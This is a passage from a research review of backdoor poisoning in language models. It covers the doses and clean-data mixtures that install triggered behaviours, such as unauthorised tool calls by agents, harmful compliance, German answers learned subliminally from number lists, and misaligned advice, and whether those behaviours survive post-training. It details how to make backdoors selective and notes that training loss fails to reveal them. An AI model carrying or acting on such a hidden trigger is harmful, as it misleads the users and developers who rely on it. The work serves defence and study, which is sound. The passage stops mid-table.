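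How easily a model could be poisoned depended on the behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ASR for harmful compliance, but its label-change backdoors had an ASR of only 2% to 15%. The label change worked on every triggered prompt in the three smallest models, but harmful compliance remained weak in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. The negative tone worked in four models and almost completely failed in the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

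There is no consistent trend with size either. Even among the three Llama models, the ASR for changing the label was 100%, 15% and 96%, in order of size, which would be hard to explain by size alone. For the negative tone it was 83%, 71% and 8%.

The size comparison is weak because the models were trained differently. Hughes and colleagues used LoRA for all the 70-billion-parameter models but sometimes trained the full weights of smaller ones, and the number of passes over the data ranged from one to six. Their learning rate was a tenth of Lelle's. That rate may be high enough for training full weights but too low for an adapter, which could explain why the negative tone was missing at 70 billion parameters, but not why the same model learned hostility to one person perfectly.

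Selecting the strongest backdoor for each model also leaves the number of poisoned examples out of the comparison. Once all the models have reached the plateau, we can't tell from their results which one needed the fewest examples. The results therefore don't contradict Lelle's finding.

### Models that leak without the trigger

The results for harmful compliance show why the ASR should be read alongside the false-trigger rate. The 12-billion-parameter model complied with 79% of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with 40% for the 70-billion-parameter model. But it also complied with 45% of requests without the trigger, while the larger model complied with none. The difference between the two rates was therefore 34 percentage points for the smaller model and 40 for the larger one.

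| Model | ASR | False-trigger rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 64% | 1% | 63 points |
| Llama 8B | 82% | 23% | 59 points |
| Llama 70B | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| Gemma 12B | 79% | 45% | 34 points |
| Llama 1B | 38% | 11% | 27 points |
| Qwen 4B | 22% | 13% | 9 points |

The margin measures how much the trigger adds to behaviour the model already shows. The 12-billion-parameter model ranks second by ASR but fourth by margin. The 4-billion-parameter model's 9-point margin is only just over two standard errors if both rates come from the 159 test prompts listed for this behaviour. Choosing the strongest of several backdoors also tends to inflate the result, so the behaviour may barely have been installed in this model.

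However, the 12-billion-parameter model already complied with 45% of requests without the trigger, so its margin could be at most 55 points. If the trigger never turned compliance into refusal, the 34-point gain means that it removed 62% of the remaining refusals, compared with 40% in the 70-billion-parameter model. By this measure, the trigger had a stronger effect in the smaller model. Reporting compliance rates both with and without the trigger avoids choosing between the two measures.

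The margin also doesn't show why a model leaks. The poison might have weakened its refusals in general, or fine-tuning alone might have. To separate these causes, Hughes and colleagues trained an unpoisoned control for each configuration. They report that where a backdoor worked, untriggered behaviour generally stayed close to that of a clean model, except for harmful compliance in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models.

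A model can have a low false-trigger rate and still barely distinguish its trigger from other text. Hughes and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model trained to change its label did so 100% of the time with the trigger and 1% of the time without it. They then inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, where the trigger would go, and 97% of them also changed the label. The model had mostly learned to respond to an added token.

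In Llama-3.1-8B, the planted trigger produced harmful compliance on 97% of requests, but the typical random token also did so on 53% in the same kind of test. More than half of the trigger's apparent effect therefore did not depend on which token was used.

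## 161 fine-tuning runs: enough poison to install, enough clean data to stay selective

Hughes and colleagues' models differed widely in how often they misbehaved without the trigger. Their benchmark did not vary poisoned and clean examples separately, so it can't show which of the two controls that rate. *SilentCall*, a September 2026 paper from the company Armada, varied them separately. The researchers fine-tuned one model 161 times on different mixtures and measured how often it misbehaved with and without the trigger after each run. They concluded that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the behaviour appears, and that clean examples keep it from appearing without the trigger.

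The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. It acted as an agent, carrying out software tasks by issuing tool calls, which are commands that another program runs. The trigger was the year stated in the system message, the text that comes before the conversation. When that message gave the chosen year, the model was meant to add one unauthorised tool call to the one the user had asked for.

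Each training conversation came in two versions. The clean version gave one of six earlier years and contained only the ordinary calls. The poisoned version was identical except that it gave the chosen year and added the extra call and its result. Every clean example was therefore a contrast example, like the refusals in Souly and colleagues' experiments. They used one refusal per poisoned example, but in these runs the two counts varied independently, from 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and from 795 to 3,181 clean ones.

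Near the transition, the researchers trained four seeds for each mixture. In every run, they trained a LoRA adapter for two passes through the data. They tested each model on 1,000 new prompts with the trigger and 1,000 without it, always taking the most probable output. They counted the behaviour as installed if the ASR was at least 90%, which it was in 63 of the 161 runs.

### A floor at about 750 poisoned examples

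No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the behaviour, even when poison made up about 49% of the training set. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

These figures are hard to explain if the share of poisoned data determines success. With 3,181 clean examples, 1,000 poisoned ones make up 24% of the data. With 795 clean examples, 250 poisoned ones would make up the same share, but no number close to 250 worked.

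The paper also groups the runs by share and reports no steady trend. The last column below shows which poison counts are possible at each share, given the range of clean-example counts in the experiment.

| Poison as a share of the data | Runs that installed | Possible poison counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | up to 560 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 140 to 1,060 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 265 to 1,710 |
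| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 430 to 2,600 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 650 to 3,181 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 970 to 3,181 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 1,480 to 3,181 |

This grouping is weaker evidence than it looks. Success rises from none of the runs to all of them across the table, and the dip from 46% to 35% between the third and fourth rows is less than one standard error because there are so few runs. But share and count can't be told apart at either end of the table, because every run in the first row had a low count and every run in the last two had a high one.

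The two successful runs in the second row must have had between 750 and 1,060 poisoned examples, since no run with fewer than 750 worked. Poisoned examples made up at most 25% of their data, so they must also have had at least 2,386 clean examples. A lucky run could therefore succeed with close to the minimum number of poisoned examples, even with three or four times the smallest amount of clean data.

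Every run made two passes over its data, so smaller training sets also meant fewer gradient steps. A set of 250 poisoned and 795 clean examples gives about 65 steps, while one of 1,000 and 3,181 gives about 261. Eight passes through the smaller set would match two passes through the larger one in both steps and poisoned presentations, but no run tested this. It is therefore unclear whether the model needs 750 different poisoned examples or about 1,500 presentations of fewer examples.

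Exceeding the floor also doesn't guarantee success. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, only two of four runs installed the behaviour. The paper gives no success probability for any single mixture, because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

### Four runs with nearly the same loss

Training loss measures how improbable the model finds the training text, and developers watch it to check that training is going well. It hardly distinguished the four runs on that mixture:

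| Final training loss | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.2743 | 99.7% |
| 0.2763 | 88.6% |
| 0.2767 | 99.6% |
| 0.2809 | 23.1% |

The losses differ by at most 0.007, while the ASR ranges from 23% to almost 100%. The run at 88.6% missed the pass mark by only 14 prompts, but the run at 23.1% missed it by a wide margin.

According to *SilentCall*, the loss does not predict which runs will install the behaviour. The failed run did have the highest loss, by more than the other three differed from each other. But with four runs, the failed one would have the highest loss by chance one time in four, and a developer who trained a single model would have no other runs to compare it with.

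A rough calculation shows why the loss is so insensitive. It averages over every token that the assistant writes, but whether to add the extra call is essentially one decision. Suppose that a poisoned conversation has 500 assistant tokens, and that the model gives the extra call a probability of 0.45 after one run and 0.55 after another. The difference in average loss on that conversation is

ln(0.55/0.45) / 500 ≈ 0.0004.

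It shrinks to about 0.0002 over a training set that is 46% poison. But the test takes the most probable output. If the probabilities were the same for every prompt, the first model would never add the call and the second always would, so the ASR would go from 0% to 100% with almost no change in the loss.

In the smaller adapter experiments, Lelle attributed the spread between seeds to which examples received the trigger. In the Armada experiment, a given poison count always used the same examples, taken from the start of one shuffled list. The four runs with different seeds still had a standard deviation of 37 points, larger than any in Lelle's sweep. The choice of examples may have mattered in Lelle's runs, but a large spread can occur even when the examples are fixed.

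### When the call escapes its trigger

The ASR alone would make many of the 63 installed models look equally successful. Two mixtures show how different they were.

The first mixture has 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 clean examples. The paper's main model, trained on this mixture, added the call on 996 of 1,000 triggered prompts and 3 of 1,000 untriggered ones, a difference of 99.3 percentage points. Three false triggers in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.06% and 0.9%, so the behaviour is selective even at the top of that range. A model trained on the clean half alone never added the call in either test.

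For the second, the paper gives summary figures, not both rates for a single mixture. Among the 11 installed models with 795 clean examples, the median false-trigger rate was 94%, so the median model added the call to 940 of 1,000 untriggered prompts. Its ASR was at least 90%, because it counted as installed. Since ASR can't exceed 100%, the trigger raised the rate by at most 6 points, and the model added the call almost regardless of the year.

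The researchers put the boundary between selective and unselective models at equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. Among models that had the behaviour installed, 31 of 36 had a false-trigger rate of 2% or less when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. If the runs were independent and the balance had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than twice in a million.

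The results by number of clean examples suggest another possible rule.

| Clean examples | Installed models | False-trigger rate of 2% or less | Median false-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Of the installed models, 34 of the 35 trained with at least 1,988 clean examples were selective, compared with 4 of the 28 trained with 1,591 or fewer. A cutoff between those two numbers misclassifies 5 of the 63 models, while the rule based on equal numbers misclassifies 12. The cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, which favours it in this comparison, but it raises the possibility that the model needs a certain number of clean examples for contrast, however much poison there is.

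The experiment can't show whether selectivity depends on the balance of poisoned and clean examples or only on the number of clean ones, because both numbers stopped at 3,181. Poisoned examples therefore never outnumbered clean ones in the last row, which supplies 23 of the 31 selective models on the favourable side of the researchers' line. Without that row, the comparison is 8 of 13 against 7 of 27, so the difference is in the same direction but much weaker. A run with 6,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples would distinguish these explanations. The model should leak if the balance matters and stay selective if only the number of clean examples matters.

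The method of testing may also help to put the line at equal numbers. Imagine a model that has learned the extra call but ignores the year. The best it can do is to give the call a probability equal to the share of training examples that contain it:

p = N / (N + B),

where N is the number of poisoned examples and B the number of clean ones. When the test takes the most probable output, this model adds the call to every prompt if N is larger than B and to none if N is smaller. In the first case its ASR is 100%, and it counts as installed although it has no conditional behaviour at all. In the second case it counts as a failure. The 90% mark would thus remove models that ignore the year only when clean data is in the majority.

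This conjecture fits the median rates of 94% and 86% in the first two rows. It also makes the floor less certain, because the smallest clean set had 795 examples, so every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples had a clean majority. A mixture of 500 poisoned and 200 clean examples might well have reached an ASR of 90%, with a similarly high false-trigger rate. So 750 is best read as a floor for mixtures in which clean examples outnumber poisoned ones. Both thresholds would follow if poisoned examples teach the model to make the call and contrast examples teach it when not to.

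### How far the two thresholds carry

The thresholds come from one model size. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, but only on 3,181 examples of each kind. It had an ASR of 99.7% and a false-trigger rate of 0.6%. This confirms that the full dose works in a larger model, but they did not test whether a smaller dose would also work.

The amount of clean data varied only fourfold. If the number of poisoned examples needed grew with the square root of the clean data, it would double over that range, and results varied so much between seeds that a doubling would be hard to detect without lucky runs like the two in the second row of the share table. Souly and colleagues' hundredfold range is stronger evidence that a bigger clean corpus gives no protection. All the clean examples here were contrast examples, so the results don't show whether unrelated conversations would also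 make the behaviour selective. There is little reason to expect that they would, since they don't train the model to withhold the call in the wrong year.

Every poisoned example also used the same trigger and the same action. A model can memorise a fixed command, but it might need more examples to learn to fit the command to the situation. The paper describes a behaviour that starts once the date reaches the chosen year. The training and test data contain that year and earlier ones but no later ones, so the model may have learned to act from that year onwards or only in that year.

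### Why 750, when other experiments needed dozens

Several fine-tuning experiments installed a behaviour with a tenth of this dose or less. Part of the gap comes from counting distinct examples instead of every time the model trains on one.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Presentations | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Change a one-word label | 23 | about 130 | 92% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | 50 to 90 | above 80% |
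| Wan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Change a label | 100 | 1,000 | 93% |
| *SilentCall* | Add a tool call | 750 to 1,000 | 1,500 to 2,000 | 90% or more in some runs |

The floor is 33 times Lelle's figure when counted in distinct examples, but about 12 times when counted in presentations. It is only 1.5 times the number of presentations in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Repetition therefore accounts for much of the gap with Wan and colleagues and a smaller part of the gap with Lelle, but counting it widens the gap with the German switch.

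Adapter settings are an unlikely explanation. Lelle and the Armada researchers both used a peak learning rate of 0.0002. The Armada adapter had four times the rank and twice the scaling factor, and in Lelle's tests a higher rank made the behaviour easier to install.

Packing can't explain the floor by itself either. Souly and colleagues found that dense batches waste some of the poison, and 750 poisoned examples among 795 clean ones put about 15 in each batch of 32. But 500 among 3,181 is still below the floor, even though it would put only four or five in each batch and spread them over nearly 230 steps. The German switch needed far fewer poisoned steps, between 50 and 90, with one poisoned example in each.

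Even if a tool call is harder to teach than a label or a language, the closest comparison suggests that this isn't the full explanation. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) also trained agents to add an unauthorised tool call after a trigger. They mixed poison into about 4,000 clean samples of customer-service work for an online shop. The ASR was 0% with 40 poisoned samples, 1% with 80, and 97% with 100, when poison made up about 2.5% of the data.

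Model size may explain part of the difference. At 200 poisoned samples, Boisvert and colleagues measured an ASR of 47% in a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The Armada model has 4 billion, close to the smallest of these. But the 3-billion-parameter model reached 47% at a dose well under a third of the Armada floor, so size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

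The training method and the test also differed. Boisvert and colleagues updated all the model's weights instead of training an adapter. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made the unauthorised call at any point in a task. Because an agent may issue many calls in one task, a modest rate per call can become a high rate per task.

The cue is another likely cause. Boisvert and colleagues placed a distinctive text in the records of the agent's work, immediately before the unauthorised call. Lelle's trigger and the German-switch trigger were also phrases that the clean examples lacked. In the Armada data, every conversation stated a date, and the model had to distinguish one year from six others and use it later in the conversation. At first the poison may have taught the model only that an extra call sometimes follows an ordinary one. When most examples are clean, a model that has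 learned only this has an ASR near zero until it also learns to use the year.

Boisvert and colleagues needed different numbers of poisoned samples on different tasks, even when teaching the same general kind of action. In a second experiment, they trained web-browsing agents on 45,000 clean samples. The attack success rate (ASR) didn't rise above zero until they used 225 poisoned samples, and it reached 99.1% with 454. The larger clean set might have raised the requirement, but so might the change from shop records to web pages, and they did not vary the two separately.

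## When adding clean examples makes the behaviour appear

In the Armada runs, clean examples kept a behaviour selective, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments they hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. *Homeopathic Learning*, a November 2026 paper by researchers from Anthropic, Truthful AI and other institutions, reports that some sets of poisoned examples had almost no effect alone but installed a backdoor when the researchers added clean examples. In the main experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers that never showed the behaviour, so the result relies on an effect called subliminal learning.

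### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a language model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. In the main experiment, detailed in their journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They discarded badly formatted responses, kept 10,000 lists, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the "student", on them for ten passes. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Lists from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls caused no such shift.

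The lists probably don't contain a coded message about owls. When Cloud and colleagues put the same lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences didn't change. Transmission also generally failed between different models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

They also prove that a small amount of transmission should be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. For squared error, the argument is short. Suppose that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on any set of inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces this difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

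Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers teachers changed by training, not by an instruction, but the owl experiment also worked with fine-tuned teachers, which the proof does cover.

### German from lists of numbers

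The main experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* adds a trigger to this set-up. It uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as both teacher and student.

1. The researchers told the teacher to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user with one particular name. That name is the trigger, and these lists are the poisoned examples.
2. The same model, without the German instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. These are the clean examples.
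3. They kept only lists of five to ten whole numbers and removed lists containing numbers with strong cultural associations. No example contained a German word.
4. They fine-tuned new copies of the original model with LoRA, using the poisoned lists alone or a mixture.
5. They asked each student ten everyday questions, five times each, with the trigger name, with other names and with no name, and measured how often it answered in German.

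| Training set | Gradient steps | German answers to the trigger name |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | about 400 | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned, repeated for longer | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned | 7,820 | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 8,210 | 72.0% |

Each row comes from three runs. The mixture's false-trigger rate was 0%. The second row shows that the extra gradient steps don't explain the effect, and the third shows that adding more poisoned examples didn't work in place of adding clean ones in this model.

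The attack success rate (ASR) rose as the researchers added clean lists. In a separate set of five runs per mixture, the ASR with 10,000 poisoned lists was 33.6% when there were 20,000 clean lists and 46.4% when there were 40,000. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poison rate, the ASR was 0% at both ends of the range and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A repeat with newly generated data peaked at 46.0%, at a poison rate of 35%, so the rise and fall is more certain than the height or position of the peak.

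The examples didn't need to be repeated. One pass through 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists gave an ASR of 84.0%, slightly higher than ten passes through a tenth as many of each. The Armada experiment couldn't separate the effect of the number of distinct examples from that of the total number of presentations. Here, the total number of presentations seems to be the better measure of dose.

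Adding clean data also raised the ASR of Gemma-3-4b-it, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters. With 15,000 poisoned lists, the ASR rose from 0% without clean data to 98.7% with the most clean data. But 200,000 poisoned lists alone gave 100%, and the model did not respond in German to other names. For this model, clean data reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. In one run, 2,500 poisoned lists among 97,500 clean ones reached 92%, compared with an average peak of 76% for 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

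### The minimum dose

Adding clean data doesn't install the behaviour if there are too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen didn't learn the behaviour from 400 poisoned ones. The attack success rate at the end of training was 18.0% with 500 poisoned lists, 70.0% with 1,500 and 72.0% with 5,000. The 18.0% figure is unreliable, because three separate sets of runs with 500 poisoned lists, 100,000 clean lists and the same batch size had average peaks of 21%, 10% and 3%.

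Too much clean data also weakened the attack at 500 poisoned lists, the smallest number that worked. The ASR peaked at 10% and 24% in the two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the attack failed completely when batches were smaller than the 128 examples used in most runs, even though smaller batches meant more gradient steps. The researchers suggest that the model needs about one poisoned example per batch. That can't be a strict requirement, because 1,500 poisoned lists among 400,000 clean ones still gave peaks above 40%, with an average of one poisoned list for every two batches.

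Souly and colleagues found the opposite problem, that packing poisoned examples densely wastes some of them. The results may differ because a number list carries only a faint trace of the instruction to speak German, which the other examples in a batch may outweigh. An explicit German answer would still have a clear effect.

### Clean examples of the same kind

Three other experiments test whether the effect depends on subliminal learning.

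In one experiment, a named user asks for a bird species, and the poisoned examples answer with a name from an 1838 book that is no longer used. The clean examples give other users names that are still in use. The conditional behaviour is answering general questions as if from the nineteenth century, such as by treating outdated technology as new.

Another setup uses reward hacking, or passing a task's stated test without doing the task as intended. Each poisoned example has a system message, called an inoculation prompt, that openly asks for reward hacking. Developers use such prompts so that a model will link the bad behaviour to the request and avoid it otherwise. The clean examples are normal answers under an ordinary system message. The trigger is the inoculation prompt, and the behaviour is giving misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice, to unrelated questions.

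The last experiment uses a small image classifier. The poisoned examples are handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The researchers then put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned.

The table gives the triggered rates, with Qwen3-8B in the first three rows.

| Behaviour | Poison alone | With matching clean data | With other clean data |
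|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 0.5% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 6.0% to 9.7% |
| Unpoisoned digits labelled 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 6.2% |

The "other" data was general instructions for the first two behaviours, four common instruction, coding and mathematics datasets for the third, and correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for the last. The amounts of data in the last two columns don't always match, but clean examples had a large effect only when they shared the poison's task and lacked its trigger.

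Replacing only half of the 20,000 clean number lists with general instructions lowered the German rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Removing the names from every example lowered it to 0% in all nine settings tested. In the bird experiment, the most effective clean data was the closest match available, giving modern names for the same species as in the poisoned data.

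The persona rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of 220 answers that the model had counted as having one. The increase would still be large if it were halved. The misalignment result is more modest, and comes from training sets of 970 examples, a fifth of them poisoned. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and the trained model's rate under the ordinary system message was about the same, at 4.5%.

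### Task or trigger

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so either could be the cue for the behaviour. The proposed explanation is that training then favours the task, because it tends to fit the data with a small adjustment to a prominent feature rather than a large adjustment to a faint one. Continuing a list of numbers is a prominent feature of the prompt, while the user's name is a minor detail. The student therefore links German to number lists and answers ordinary questions, which contain no such lists, in English. Clean number lists rule out the task as the cue, so the student links German to the name instead.

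The paper expresses this as a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients. With N poisoned and B clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the fit assigns to the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + c/N + c/(a + qB)].

Here a is the strength of the penalty against assigning the behaviour to the task, and c is the strength of the penalty against assigning it to the trigger. The value of a is much smaller than c. The factor q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data from the same task. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples. If q is 0, clean data has no effect. If N is small, the term c/N keeps L low however much clean data there is.

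The model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, also fit this account. The researchers measured how far training had shifted these states in the same direction as an instruction to speak German does. In a student trained only on poison, the shift was 100 units for the trigger name and 51 for other names. In a student trained on the mixture, it was 600 for the trigger name, and almost none of the shift for other names was towards German. The researchers compared only one student of each kind.

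The regression wrongly predicts that poison alone fails at any dose. Gemma learned the behaviour from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone, and Qwen learned it from 30,000 when the researchers added the name after the teacher had written the lists. The regression also doesn't model batches, so it can't explain why extra clean data weakened the 500-list dose.

The regression leaves out some effects of the training method. Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. All nine Gemma runs that updated the full weights learned the German behaviour, though six later lost it. None of the nine comparable adapter runs lost it. Learning the behaviour therefore did not require an adapter, whereas *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to the adapter.

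### Poison that shows the behaviour

These language-model experiments test for a behaviour that the poisoned examples don't contain. The examples contain number lists, bird names or reward hacks, and the tests check whether the model produces German, adopts a persona or gives harmful advice. Most of the experiments described earlier put the behaviour itself in the training examples and tested it on similar prompts.

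The same image classifier can be used for both kinds of test. The researchers poisoned digits from 0 to 4. Training with poison alone made the classifier label nearly every patched digit in this range as 7, but it also gave that label to 83.5% of the same digits without the patch. Adding clean digits removed these false triggers. It also created a backdoor on the other digits, where poison alone had produced almost none.

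The regression predicts both results. The paper applies it to test prompts that lack the training task, but the same fit can also be used for prompts that include it. The figures below use the same constants, with 5,000 poisoned examples and either no clean examples or 100,000 matching ones. A value of 1 means the full behaviour.

| Test prompt | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Training task, with trigger | 0.99 | 0.77 |
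| Training task, without trigger | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Different task, with trigger | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Different task, without trigger | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows resemble the Armada experiment, where models trained with few clean examples added the unauthorised call regardless of the year. So when explicit poison is tested on its own task, clean data should mainly reduce false triggers and may slightly weaken the triggered behaviour.

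Testing a model on a different task from the one it was trained on doesn't guarantee the effect, though. The researchers also trained Qwen on openly risky financial advice and tested it on questions about many other subjects. With an inoculation prompt as the trigger, 200 or more poisoned examples, with no clean ones, made at least 44% of its triggered answers misaligned. With this dataset, they found no case where the behaviour needed clean data to appear.

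With the same dataset, adding clean data suppressed the behaviour only where no trigger set it apart from ordinary prompts. Without a trigger, 1,500 examples of risky advice made 19% to 25% of answers misaligned, and adding 30,000 general instructions reduced that to 3% to 6%, about the level of the untrained model. When the poisoned examples in the same mixture had the trigger, the model gave misaligned answers to 49% to 54% of prompts with the trigger and at most 5.4% of prompts without it.

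This also helps reconcile the new result with the flat curves of Souly and colleagues. Their poisoned fine-tuning sets always included contrast examples, so the curves show only the effect of adding clean data to a training set that already has some contrast.

The doses needed for explicit poison don't carry over to indirect poison either. Souly and colleagues' explicit German switch needed 50 to 90 presentations in GPT-3.5-turbo, while 5,000 presentations (500 number lists shown ten times each) were barely enough for Qwen. The models differ, but a gap of more than fiftyfold suggests that indirect poison is much less effective. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary of the work, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) limit their claim to small models and datasets they constructed. They did not test pretraining, where ordinary text without the trigger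 nearly always surrounds the poison.

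## Poisoned pretraining followed by clean post-training: one dose, three model sizes

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so the practical effect of poison depends on what survives post-training. The 250-document experiment left open whether a backdoor survives that stage and how much model size matters on its own. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests both by pretraining models of three sizes on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, then post-training them on clean data. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design in 2024, but their gibberish behaviour was so easy to install that most models scored near the maximum. The new study used a behaviour that is harder to install, and the largest model showed it far more often than the smallest.

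### Half a million documents in every corpus

The models had 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poisoned. The paper's lower doses average about 200 tokens per poisoned document, so 0.1% would be roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document experiment.

The poison taught the models to issue one fixed, unauthorised command when the trigger was present. The researchers tried two triggers, in separate models. One was a rare string, which the researchers placed in background text attached to an unrelated task during testing. The other was an ordinary kind of text that users might well include in their own requests, and the researchers tested it with examples that were not in the poison.

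Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training, which turned it into an agent that works at a command line:

- Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line work and half general tasks, plus 15,000 safety examples.
- Preference optimisation made three passes over 9,369 pairs of responses about safety.
- Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose answers a program could check.

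The researchers trained three seeds for each combination of size and trigger, with the same learning rates at every size.

### One hit in 32 attempts

Each model answered about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger, 32 times per prompt, with some randomness. The table shows Pass@32 (at least one hit in 32 attempts) and Pass@1 (a hit in a single attempt) after post-training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

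| Trigger | Parameters | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5% to 30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0% to 1.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4% to 83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5% to 25.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2% to 61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0% to 3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0% to 0.2%) |
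| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0% to 1.1%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2% to 4.0%) |

The model with the 92.7% figure produces the command only about half the time when it is sent a single triggered request. Most of the fine-tuning experiments took one answer per prompt, so their results are best compared with the single-attempt rates. At those rates, none of the 18 models would reach the 90% pass mark that the Armada researchers used.

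The two scores together also show how the behaviour is spread over prompts. The strongest of the 4-billion-parameter models with the rare string had a Pass@1 of 3.96%. If every attempt on every prompt had that same chance, the command would appear at least once on

1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%

of prompts. It appeared on only 20.0%. On those prompts it came up in about one attempt in five (3.96/20.0), and on the other 80% it never came up in 32 attempts. So repeating a request helps much less than the simple formula suggests, because the model is susceptible on some prompts and close to immune on others.

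False triggers were rare. After post-training, no poisoned model issued the command on 300 general command-line tasks. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string prompts or replaced with a neutral identifier, at most 0.06% of single attempts contained the command, and at most 1.0% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 attempts. The 1.0% figure is well below the 10.5% for the largest models with the trigger, but not far below the 2.1% for the smallest, where the behaviour was at best very weakly installed.

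For the ordinary-text trigger, the appendix reports only the general tasks as a control. The triggered prompts differ from these in more than the trigger, because they all ask the agent to set something up. A model that issued the command on any set-up request would have produced the same figures. Unpoisoned models never issued the command on any test, so the poison certainly caused the behaviour, but the evidence that the poisoned models respond to the trigger itself is weaker here than for the rare string.

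### The effect of size

With the ordinary-text trigger, all three 4-billion-parameter models scored higher than all six smaller ones. If size made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 84. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap, so it is less certain that scores rise between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. With the rare-string trigger, average scores also rise with size, but the best 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the worst 4-billion-parameter one.

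The choice of score changes how large the effect looks. From 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, Pass@32 rises by a factor of 1.8 and Pass@1 by a factor of 4.7. Pass@32 rises less because it starts closer to 100%.

All three models were trained with the same corpus, dose and settings, so this is the cleanest evidence so far that the same poison has a stronger effect on a larger model. It extends Lelle's finding for fine-tuned adapters, where the larger of two models needed fewer poisoned examples, to pretraining. The comparison is still uneven because the fixed corpus gives the smallest model 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, and a single learning rate may not suit all three sizes equally well.

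The experiment also leaves open how model size helps. A larger model may learn more from the poisoned data, lose less of it in post-training, or be better at acting on what it has learned. The third possibility is plausible because the poisoned data described the behaviour in prose, and the model had to carry it out in a kind of conversation absent from that data. A small model might have learned the rule but failed to apply it.

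### What post-training did to the behaviour

The average Pass@32 at each stage shows little sign of a backdoor wearing away.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
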